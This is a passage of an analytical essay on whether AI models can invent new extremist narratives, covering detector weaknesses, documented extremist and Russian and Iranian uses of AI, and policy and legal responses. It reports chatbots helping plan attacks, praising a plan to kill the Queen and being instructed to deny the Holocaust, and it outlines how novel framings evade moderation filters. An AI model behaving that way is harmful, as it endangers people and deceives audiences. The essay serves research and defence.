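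The Persian test used posts older than the training data, but platforms need detectors that work on future posts, which is probably harder. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compared language models trained on text from different years and found that they predicted text written after their training period less well than text written equally long before it. The models were predicting ordinary text, so the result only suggests what would happen with hate speech.

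Some of the apparent ageing of detection systems may simply reflect words gaining new meanings. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested their 20 models on Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022. On later posts, most models were worse at identifying hateful content and better at identifying harmless content. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.762 to 0.603. The researchers suggest that models rely on older word associations, such as "gammon" with ham, and miss newer ones, such as its use as a political insult.

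However, the mix of posts changed too. One weak model, which evidently called every post harmless, had an F1 of 0.671 on harmless posts in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022. Such a model's F1 is 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of posts that are harmless, so that share must have risen from about 50% to 71%. Hateful posts became rarer, and F1 for a rarer category is lower even when a detector's error rates stay the same. If GPT-4o had kept its 2017 error rates, its score would still have dropped to about 0.63. Most of the decline in its score is therefore probably not due to ageing, though changes in language may explain the rest.

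### Models that apply a written policy

Some detection models work from a written policy, so developers can cover a new narrative by rewriting the policy. This is much quicker than collecting thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends these models for emerging or changing harms, and for developers who lack enough examples to train a classifier.

Their accuracy is respectable but not outstanding. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model was right on 46.3% of texts when it had to apply several policies at once and one wrong verdict made the whole answer count as wrong. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode scored 43.2%. On an older public test set, both sizes of the model had an F1 of 82.9%. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

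Reading a policy for every post is also slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content its own policy-reading model examines. This is a serious weakness for new material, because if the fast classifier doesn't flag the inspectors' story, the model that could have interpreted it never examines it.

Policy-reading models also struggle with reclaimed slurs, insults that the people they target have adopted for themselves, often as a sign of pride or friendship. They are the reverse of coded language because the word looks hostile but the meaning is friendly. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general models, four moderation models and Perspective on 300 posts that contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the community the slur targets had judged each post.

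The models agreed poorly with the community. Chance and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Values ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three slurs. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that labeled every post as reclaimed would have been about 59% accurate, and only two systems ever beat that. One moderation model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Most systems did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, so these errors would silence some groups more than others.

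The test somewhat disadvantaged the models. When the annotators judged whether a use was reclaimed, they assumed that the author belonged to the group, which a detector often can't determine. WildGuard's developers had also designed it for requests to chatbots. But a platform that used these systems on ordinary posts would face the same difficulties.

Explaining reclaimed language in the policy improved several models' scores. ShieldGemma's F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but it also became more lenient towards hostile uses, so it wasn't much better at telling the two apart. Two other models got worse. Chance and Chang found that the added definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. A moderator who adds a paragraph about a new extremist story to the policy should therefore test whether the model's decisions have improved, and not rely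 on explanations that repeat the paragraph.

### What an overall score can hide

Suppose a platform receives a million posts, of which 1,000 are extremist. Of these, 900 tell familiar stories and 100 have a new framing. The detector catches 90% of the familiar ones and 40% of the new ones, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless posts. Recall is the share of extremist posts that it catches:

(0.90 × 900 + 0.40 × 100) / 1,000 = (810 + 40) / 1,000 = 85%

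A recall of 85% looks good, but readers can't tell from it that the detector misses most of the new posts. The second column shows what happens if half of the extremist posts have a new framing and the detector stays the same.

| | 100 posts with a new framing | 500 posts with a new framing |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar posts caught | 810 of 900 | 450 of 500 |
| New posts caught | 40 of 100 | 200 of 500 |
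| Overall recall | 85% | 65% |
| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Extremist share of flagged posts | 7.8% | 6.1% |
| Accuracy | 98.99% | 98.97% |

Recall falls by 20 points, but accuracy hardly changes because almost all the posts are harmless. A detector that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate. Even in the first column, only about 8% of flagged posts are extremist, so reviewers also have to read about a dozen harmless posts for every extremist one.

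The platform might not notice the change, since it knows only what the detector has flagged. The number of flagged posts falls from 10,840 to 10,640, and a public holiday could cause a drop of that size. To measure recall directly, reviewers would have to search the unflagged posts for extremist ones. In the first column, they would need to read about 16,500 unflagged posts to find one with the new framing.

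### Finding what the detectors miss

Better testing would at least reveal the problem. If developers split their posts into training and test sets at random, reworded versions of the same story end up in both, and stories the detector has already seen inflate its score. Training on posts up to a certain date and testing on later ones avoids much of this. Undated benchmarks are a poor substitute. On four of them, a model's rank had no reliable relation to its rank in the year-by-year tests by Di Bonaventura and colleagues.

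Even when the training and test data are split by date, most test posts will repeat old narratives, so developers should report recall separately for new framings, however few there are. A stricter test would keep a whole narrative out of the training data. For example, developers could train a detector on everything about the band and then test whether it recognises the story about the inspectors.

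Software can also search for emerging terms. Ali and colleagues started with 749 known toxic words and used embeddings to find words that appear in similar contexts (cosine similarity of at least 0.75). People then checked every candidate and rejected 36%. This works well for new insults that replace old ones in a sentence. It would work less well for "damp evening", which mostly appears next to remarks about the weather.

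Franzese and colleagues looked for words, such as "snowflake", that have gained a derogatory meaning while keeping their ordinary one. They started with 21,263 entries from nine existing lists, compared how people used the words in newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024, and ended with 19 words. These words are useful for testing how detectors handle ambiguity. But every candidate had to be on an existing list and have an entry in the online dictionary Wiktionary, so the method can't discover coded words that nobody has recorded yet.

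Clustering, which groups posts by similarity, can find a story even if no one knows its vocabulary in advance. In *LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives*, Schneider, Steuber and Dreo Rodosek (2026) reduced more than 1.2 million posts to 41 groups, few enough for a person to read through. Before clustering, however, a language model discarded the posts it classified as harmless, using a prompt that listed documented campaign narratives and examples of legitimate criticism. This filter could discard a story that resembled none of the listed campaigns.

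Comparing roles as well as wording helps with detection, as it does with measuring novelty. *A Structured Clustering Approach for Inducing Media Narratives* (2026) groups stories by who appears as the victim, the threat and the hero. Speed also matters. *Online Density-Based Clustering for Real-Time Narrative Evolution Monitoring* (2026) tests methods that add each day's posts to existing groups without sorting everything again.

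*Cross-Platform Narrative Prediction* (2025) reports the most encouraging result. Its system processed 5.7 million posts from April to November 2024 in chronological order. It gave a high risk score to the false claim that Haitian immigrants were eating pets, and did so before the claim became widely known. Posts on X making the claim then rose from 1,100 to more than 9,000 in a day. This is evidence about elaboration, because the new rumour targeted a familiar enemy. The published case studies also cover only cases where the system was right, so they can't show how often it raised false alarms.

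Some warning signs don't depend on content. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026) counts a new framing of an old event as an emerging narrative, and recommends watching for unusual patterns of spread. One tool it mentions is the Hawkes process, a model in which every post temporarily raises the chance of further posts. If each post sets off n others on average, and n is below 1, a single post leads to an average of 1 / (1 − n) posts, including itself. That is two posts at n = 0.5 and ten at n = 0.9. A sudden rise in n would give moderators reason to check a story even if no detector had recognised it. Harmless posts such as jokes and football results also spread quickly, so someone still has to read them.

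Account behaviour can help in a similar way. Fifty new accounts that post about the kilogram within the same minute deserve attention whatever they write. Information about who owns an account is different. The example prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the model an account's name, description and stated country. These details might clarify an ambiguous post, but they could also lead a model to treat the same words differently depending on where their author lives.

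All these methods rely on a person to decide whether a strange new story is extremist, and most reviewers aren't in a position to do that. According to Chakrabarti and colleagues, large platforms give front-line reviewers strict rules and mostly forbid them to use their own judgement, so that thousands of people reach consistent decisions. A reviewer who found the inspectors' story alarming might have to approve it because it broke no rule. The specialists who are allowed to use judgement see only a tiny fraction of posts, so platforms would need to let front-line reviewers refer a post to them simply because it seems new.

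Experts' judgements can also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studies systems that hand difficult posts to a person, and cites evidence that people's judgements of abusive language shift from one labelling session to the next. Its hate speech experiment simulated reviewers who gradually got worse, or who improved with practice and then tired. If reviewers label more posts as extremist in June than in May, the cause may be a change in the posts or in the reviewers. Mixing some of May's posts into June's batch would help to tell which.

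### Does it help that models repeat themselves?

Language models tend to repeat the same few stories, which should make their output easier to detect. The two *HateBench* studies seem to support this, since the detectors scored higher on model-written texts than on human posts. When Shen and colleagues plotted samples of both, the human posts were also more scattered. But the comparison favours higher scores on the model-written texts, because they answered six simple requests, whereas the human posts came from three platforms and from conversations on any subject.

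Post-trained models tend to tell one story in many different words. This repetition probably helps detectors that cluster texts by meaning or by the roles in a story much more than it helps hash matching, which gains almost nothing because the wording differs. If a hundred accounts ask chatbots for a leaflet against the band, most of the results may fall into one or two groups, and an expert could deal with each group in a single decision. Moderators could also ask the same chatbots for harmless stories of a similar type to learn which plots they produce most often.

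Many people use chatbots to write ordinary posts, so two strangers could easily publish near-identical complaints about drains. Similarity alone is therefore not a sign of wrongdoing. As more people write this way, similar wording becomes weaker evidence that accounts are working together.

Looking for repetition also helps least with the newest material. A propagandist who generates thousands of stories and publishes only the strangest discards the ones that resemble one another. The published story would start as a single post with no similar posts to group it with, so clustering would find it only after other people began copying it.

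## What novelty adds to the risk of misuse

A new extremist narrative that gets past every detector causes harm only if people see it, some of them believe it, and someone acts on it. A language model can help a propagandist with all of these steps, and most of that help doesn't require a new narrative.

### From a text to an attack

Four steps lead from a text to violence: production, distribution, uptake and action. Once a narrative exists, the expected number of people who act on it is

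readers × share of readers who take it up × share of those who act.

Suppose the leaflet against the brass band reaches 10,000 people, 2% of them believe it, and one in a thousand of those steals a tuba. The expected number of thefts is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.2, or one for every five such leaflets. The story about the inspectors might reach 30,000 people because no filter detects it, but convince only 1% because hardly anybody had a grudge against inspectors. If one in a thousand of those convinced also acts on it, the expected number of incidents is 0.3. If the story convinced only 0.5%, the number would fall to 0.15, and the old story would be more dangerous.

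Novelty adds little to the production of extremist narratives, since anyone can quickly make up a new enemy. It can make them easier to spread, because detectors trained on old posts may miss them. But in most cases it probably makes people less likely to believe them, because an old story reaches people who already half believe it, as polls about QAnon suggest.

A narrative that names a new enemy gives extremists new targets, such as inspectors of weights and measures, whom nobody guards. Something similar has happened with stories that people made up. Britain's reviewer of terrorism laws mentions plots in 2023 against 5G phone masts, which few people opposed before conspiracy theories about them spread.

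### Hall's seven categories

That reviewer is Jonathan Hall, a barrister who reports to Parliament every year. *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) sorts the possible terrorist harms of generative AI into seven categories. The last column of the table is not Hall's.

| Category | What Hall has in mind | Does it need a new narrative? |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda productivity | Quicker and cheaper translation, artwork and text | No |
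| Propaganda innovation | New-looking formats and tailored messages | Rarely |
| Chatbot radicalisation | Private conversations that draw a lonely person towards violence | No, though a long conversation might produce one |
| Attack facilitation | Help with planning familiar kinds of attack | No |
| Attack innovation | New methods of attack | No |
| Moderation evasion | Material that automatic filters don't recognise | No, altered copies are often enough |
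| Social degradation | Falsehoods that turn groups against one another or against the state | No, though a new one would serve |

Hall's examples of "propaganda innovation" are mostly new forms for old content, such as racist games, deepfakes of dead leaders, and terrorist themes redrawn as cartoons. Hall also imagines propagandists adjusting a narrative to fit local news, which is elaboration rather than invention. The category leaves room for entirely new kinds of propaganda, without specifying what they would be.

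Hall calls moderation evasion "a clear and present danger" because platforms rely so heavily on automatic filters. But propagandists can post in places that nobody moderates, and Hall suspects that many won't bother to fool a filter. Those who do can usually succeed with a translation or an edited picture, so they would seldom need a new narrative.

Hall doubts that every group would want machine-written propaganda. Al-Qaeda, for instance, values authentic messages from senior leaders, and some terrorists may not trust a bot to get the ideology right. Floods of synthetic material could put supporters off, or make them suspect that genuine material is fake. But Hall expects enthusiasm from far-right forums and conspiracy theorists, who "revel in creative nastiness". In *AI Extremism*, Baele and Brace (2024) use "legitimacy hazard" for the risk that supporters respect a group less for relying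 on AI, and "authenticity depletion" for the risk that its material no longer seems genuine.

These doubts are stronger for invention than for translation, because a translated sermon still has a revered author, while a doctrine from a chatbot has no authority behind it. But a propagandist could hide the doctrine's origin. Experts on ISIS mistook synthetic paragraphs for real ones, and QAnon grew around an anonymous poster. So the demand for authenticity is a stronger barrier to invented doctrine in movements with known leaders and settled beliefs than in leaderless ones.

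### What extremists have done with AI

The Program on Extremism's *Global Extremism Papers* (2026) lists some established extremist uses of AI: supporters of Islamic State (ISIS) circulate AI-made news bulletins within hours of an attack, neo-Nazi networks produce images in bulk, and automatic translation carries propaganda into other languages at almost no cost. It adds that the wider threats are "asserted more often than they are measured".

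VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) compares jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists and nihilistic groups, and finds that they use the same image generators quite differently. Jihadists favour lions, horses and scenes of prayer, many of which recall official ISIS propaganda. The extreme right draws on its existing lore, for example by putting the Christchurch gunman on a child's pink bicycle. Like the "slop jihad" videos, these new pictures show heroes the movements already had.

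Extremists also have their own chatbots, or at least sympathetic ones. CREST cites a 2024 Wired report that Gab, a social network popular with the far right, had instructed its chatbots to deny the Holocaust. Such an instruction makes a model reliably repeat an old falsehood, and a bot that produced a different narrative would be failing to follow it. Hall found that some ready-made "terrorist" chatbots would promote terrorism, but what they wrote depended overwhelmingly on the question, and an imitation Osama bin Laden will also answer a request for a lemon sponge recipe.

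Chatbots' help with attacks has grown faster than anything resembling new doctrine. When Hall's report came out in July 2025, Hall knew of one case worldwide in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed an attack plan. A man had told his virtual girlfriend that he meant to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and the chatbot had called the idea wise. By October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague had analysed twelve violent plots in which chatbots had played a part, in *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026). Former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram told Juelich that they had begun using AI years earlier, and *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes its use in combat and daily operations.

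Safety tests focus on the same kind of help. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, put terrorism-related requests to 27 models. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that three in five failed, while ICCT reports that a third gave answers useful to terrorists, presumably a stricter measure of failure.

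In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief for the Washington think tank CSIS, Subrahmanian (2026) expects AI to lower barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning without transforming terrorism overnight. According to HSToday's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Terrorism by Expanding Existing Threats*, AI is more likely to strengthen existing trends than to create new forms of terrorism. A terrorism researcher writing in Asia Times finds that argument convincing but adds that al-Qaeda and Islamic State think about the technology differently, which fits Hall's expectation that adoption would vary between groups.

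None of these sources documents a new extremist doctrine that a model wrote and a movement adopted. This is only moderate evidence that there isn't one. ICCT left out propaganda to study plots, and researchers who collect propaganda usually recognise it by its familiar names and symbols, so they might not recognise a new doctrine as extremist.

A fairly new enemy has appeared without any model having to invent it. The Program on Extremism describes hostility towards AI, including its companies and infrastructure, as an emerging grievance that can mobilise people. ICCT mentions the heads of AI companies and data centres as possible targets. By October 2026 there had been enough anti-AI violence to study, and *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) examines the record and compares it with how earlier terrorist causes emerged. The narrative is partly old, since opponents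 of technology have used violence before. But people now have jobs to lose to AI, a change that no text could have brought about.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best measurements of what AI adds to a real campaign come from a state-backed operation, not an extremist group. DC Weekly, part of a Russian influence network, posed as an American news site with made-up journalists. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from other outlets word for word. Then it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the site's articles from before and after the change, using the 22,889 it published between April and November 2023.

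The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times that of the busier part of the earlier period. Its sources also became more varied, since the model could translate Russian state media and slant mainstream American articles the way the operators wanted. Notes from the model, left in some articles by mistake, show that its instructions included favouring Republicans and sounding cynical about NATO.

Wack and colleagues also report that the diversity of topics almost doubled. The figures behind this are an average entropy of 0.29 before the change and 0.45 after it, which is a rise of about 55%. Entropy here measures how evenly an article's content is spread over 28 topics that software had extracted from the texts:

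H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of topic i in the article. An article that sticks to one topic scores 0, and one split evenly between two scores 0.69. The researchers calculated this for every article and then took the average, so strictly speaking the rise shows that individual articles mixed more topics. A site with one single-minded article on each of the 28 topics would score close to 0, however varied it looked to a reader. Better evidence of a change in coverage comes from a separate classifier, whose average score for mentions of guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83. The increase remained after the researchers controlled for coverage of Ukraine and Israel.

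To test persuasion, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. The experiment extends *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), which found that GPT-3's propaganda could match the human original under certain conditions if a person edited the prompts or picked the best outputs.

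In all of this, the model reworded, translated and slanted other people's articles. Its output made the site look like a busy newspaper, which was useful because the site also helped to spread more than a dozen entirely fictional stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media posts and some members of the US Congress repeated the false claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues call the fictional stories carefully crafted and don't attribute them to AI. A new claim about a familiar villain, which is elaboration, therefore spread much further than the site's thousands of rewritten articles.

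### OpenAI's account of October 2026

Three years later, influence campaigns still worked in much the same way. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian operation whose accounts the company had banned. The Russian operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently did not know who employed them. Its main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, much of the centre's published work seemed to be genuine research by those employees. The operators used ChatGPT to help forge supposedly leaked documents and write audio scripts, and some of the resulting claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

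The operators mainly used ChatGPT for a more mundane task, writing reports to their superiors. Huo (2026) also notes this use in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*.

OpenAI rates influence campaigns from one to six by how far they spread beyond their original audience. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Russian operation got a five, the first the company had disrupted at that level. OpenAI gave a China-linked cluster of accounts a one because it stayed on a single platform and showed no sign of spreading. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed a campaign that had an elaborate website full of copied academic work but reached only small audiences.

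The Iranian operators used seven false names to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. At the same time, they generated batches of social media comments, which hardly anybody noticed. The same people used the same model for both, so the difference came from having an editor and an existing readership. OpenAI said the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

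The table compares novelty with the other kinds of help a model can give.

| Help from the model | Step it mainly serves | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Production | DC Weekly's output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level |
| Translation | Production, distribution | Extremists and state operators both use it routinely |
| Tailoring | Uptake | Hall thinks it possible; Wack and colleagues cite research that found limits to it |
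| One-to-one persuasion | Uptake | Three leading chatbots raised belief in familiar theories in a 2026 experiment |
| New formats | Distribution, uptake | Common in memes and videos, with some large audiences |
| New enemies or plots | Distribution, choice of target | No documented case in an extremist movement |

### Ten thousand attempts

Somebody who worries about invention can reply that it only has to work once. A model can write any number of narratives, and even if nearly all of them fail, one might catch on. If each has a probability p of spreading and they succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one of n spreads is

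1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a hundred attempts give a 1% chance of at least one success, and 10,000 attempts give a 63% chance. A group that could write a hundred stories by hand would gain a great deal from a model that wrote the other 9,900.

Nobody has measured p, and the answer depends almost entirely on it. If p is one in a million, 10,000 attempts give about a 1% chance of at least one success. The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful. In the table, only one thing changes at a time, and the average chance per narrative stays at 1 in 10,000 except where the propagandist selects among narratives.

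| Situation | Chance that at least one spreads |
|---|---|
| 100 independent narratives | 1% |
| 10,000 independent narratives | 63% |
| 10,000 texts that tell only 50 different stories | 0.5% |
| 10,000 narratives, of which the public notices 500 | 4.9% |
| 10,000 narratives in one month, when only one month in ten is favourable | 10% |
| The best 100 out of 10,000, each with a chance of 1 in 500 | 18% |

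The third row assumes that retelling a failed story in other words doesn't help it, which is too strict but points in the right direction. Post-trained models return to the same few stories, so 10,000 requests give far fewer than 10,000 separate chances of success. Attention is also limited, and the Iranian comments show how easily machine-written text goes unread. The row about favourable months accounts for the influence of events, which mattered so much to the "Great Replacement", by assuming that all the attempts fail in a bad month.

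People also invent narratives without a model. If users of anonymous forums already post 100,000 new ones a year with the same chance of success, about ten will spread anyway, and another 10,000 from a model would add about one. The model would then increase the number that spread worldwide by 10%, although the increase for the one small group using it would be much larger.

The last row shows why selection matters. A propagandist might try 10,000 narratives on small audiences and promote only the hundred that did best. If each of those has a 1 in 500 chance of spreading, the chance that at least one spreads is 18%, compared with 1% for a hundred chosen at random. Selection directs scarce attention to the stories that were already most likely to spread, without improving any of them. Writing and testing variations on the winners could go further, because the second batch might contain better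 stories than any in the first.

Parts of this process already exist. Notes left in DC Weekly's articles show that a model scored source articles for importance, probably to help decide which ones to use. But it scored them before anybody had read them, and models are poor judges of a good story. Real audience response would be a much better guide. *When AI Agents Recruit The Future of Extremist Radicalisation Online* argues that AI agents, which can plan, use other software and coordinate helpers, may become the next major challenge. Such agents could in principle run the whole cycle of writing, posting, measuring and rewriting.

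Anyone testing extremist stories through thousands of posts would need many accounts, whose behaviour may give them away. Early popularity is also a poor guide to which stories will last, as the slow start of Camus's book shows. The testing would probably find shareable stories quickly but durable ones only by luck. It would also favour stories about familiar enemies, because it selects for what test audiences already like.

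### Two views of the danger

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Baele contrasts an alarming diagnosis of extremist AI use with an opposing one. The disagreement about whether models can invent new narratives is separate, because people on either side of it can find extremist AI use alarming.

One side holds that old material is dangerous enough. The Buffalo gunman, for example, copied from the Christchurch manifesto and needed no new idea. Chatbots can already make familiar conspiracy theories more convincing and help people plan attacks for motives they already have. On format, Hall similarly argues that extremely persuasive terrorist propaganda exists with or without AI. Cosgrove, Livermore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Countering terrorist propaganda in the age of AI* that the time between recruitment and action has shrunk over 25 years and that AI could shrink it further. They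 conclude that governments should limit access to terrorist propaganda in the first place.

The other side can point out that limiting access works only for propaganda that somebody has identified. If a narrative were new, detectors would have no examples of it, teachers would have no rebuttal ready, and the people it targeted would have no protection. It could also do harm for centuries, as the medieval accusation of ritual murder has, and withdrawing the model that produced it wouldn't stop people from repeating it. On this view, even a very small probability of such an invention deserves attention because the harm could be so large.

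The evidence favours the first view as a description of the present, since every documented harm involves old narratives. The second is a reasonable worry about a rare event, but it applies equally to any aggrieved person with internet access. It becomes a worry about AI in particular only if models get much better than people at finding stories that others adopt, and there is no evidence so far that they are.

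#### Evaluations

If familiar narratives are the main danger, evaluators should measure how much a model helps extremists do what they already do. In the second part of *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) recommend separate tests for each kind of extremist, because a generic category of "violent extremist content" misses differences in language and symbols. They also warn that platforms and regulators tend to set their thresholds for action around weapons, attack plans and open incitement, and that much AI-made material falls below those thresholds.

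Tests modelled on known movements would hardly detect invention. Evaluators could instead use the archive of leaflets from an imaginary village. Following the argument from many attempts, they should generate thousands of stories, count the different enemies and plots, have a panel choose the most convincing stories, and compare those with the best ones people wrote. If the model's count levels off at 50 while the count for human stories keeps rising, the 63% in the table is irrelevant to that model.

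#### Developers' safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a developer typically names dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and commits to safeguards once a model crosses it. This approach doesn't suit propaganda very well, whether the concern is recombining old narratives or inventing new ones. Every current model can reword and translate, so models have already crossed any threshold for those abilities. A developer could set a threshold for invention, but a model that crossed it would also be an excellent assistant to novelists, and the developer could hardly forbid it to invent villains for their fiction.

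Developers can police users' behavior more easily than the originality of what they generate. A user who requests hostile stories by the thousand, and keeps returning with figures on how the last batch performed, is running the selection process described above. A developer can notice this pattern whether the stories are old or new. OpenAI's reports on influence campaigns show that companies investigate accounts this way.

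Platforms can't see the requests behind the posts they host, and developers, who can, usually don't know what happens to the text afterwards. Czerwinsky and Macdonald therefore want AI companies and platforms to routinely exchange warning signs. They point to a group that GIFCT, the technology industry's counter-terrorism forum, set up for its members in early 2026, and to the Frontier Model Forum, where the leading AI developers already share safety information. Such exchanges could also establish whether a person or a chatbot came up with a particular story.

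#### Law

Whether a narrative is new mostly doesn't matter under British law. Anyone who publishes a text that encourages terrorism can be guilty of an offence, and as Hall notes, people who use AI to write propaganda know what it contains before they publish it. The story about the inspectors would be treated like any other if it urged people to attack them. Novelty does matter for one group of offences, those that concern support for organisations the government has banned, because a movement that formed last week around a new story won't be on the list.

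If a chatbot posts propaganda by itself on a public platform, prosecutors would have to prove that the person who prompted it understood the likely consequences of what it would publish. This becomes harder as the bot's output becomes more inventive and less predictable. Hall compares generative AI to a "wicked child", capable of harm but not legally responsible for it. In a private conversation, a chatbot can encourage terrorism without anybody committing a terrorism offence, unless the user starts preparing an attack or acquires instructions for one.

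Hall considers a new offence of making or supplying a program designed for such purposes, modelled on the existing law against hacking tools. Hall prefers to aim the offence at programs designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexuality, because it would be very hard to prove that somebody had designed a chatbot to produce the narrow range of texts that terrorism law covers. Hall thinks this would probably cover most terrorist propaganda, which seems right for old narratives. It would not cover a program that invented enemies such as weights inspectors, who have only their employer in common.

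Extending the offence to hatred of any group would close that gap but would also threaten satirists and game designers, and Hall already worries about criminalising satire. Hall takes seriously the objection that Parliament shouldn't legislate for "purely theoretical use cases", and says there is little evidence of an existing problem with terrorist chatbots. There is even less evidence of a problem with invented enemies, and anyone who published a call to attack the inspectors would already be breaking the law.
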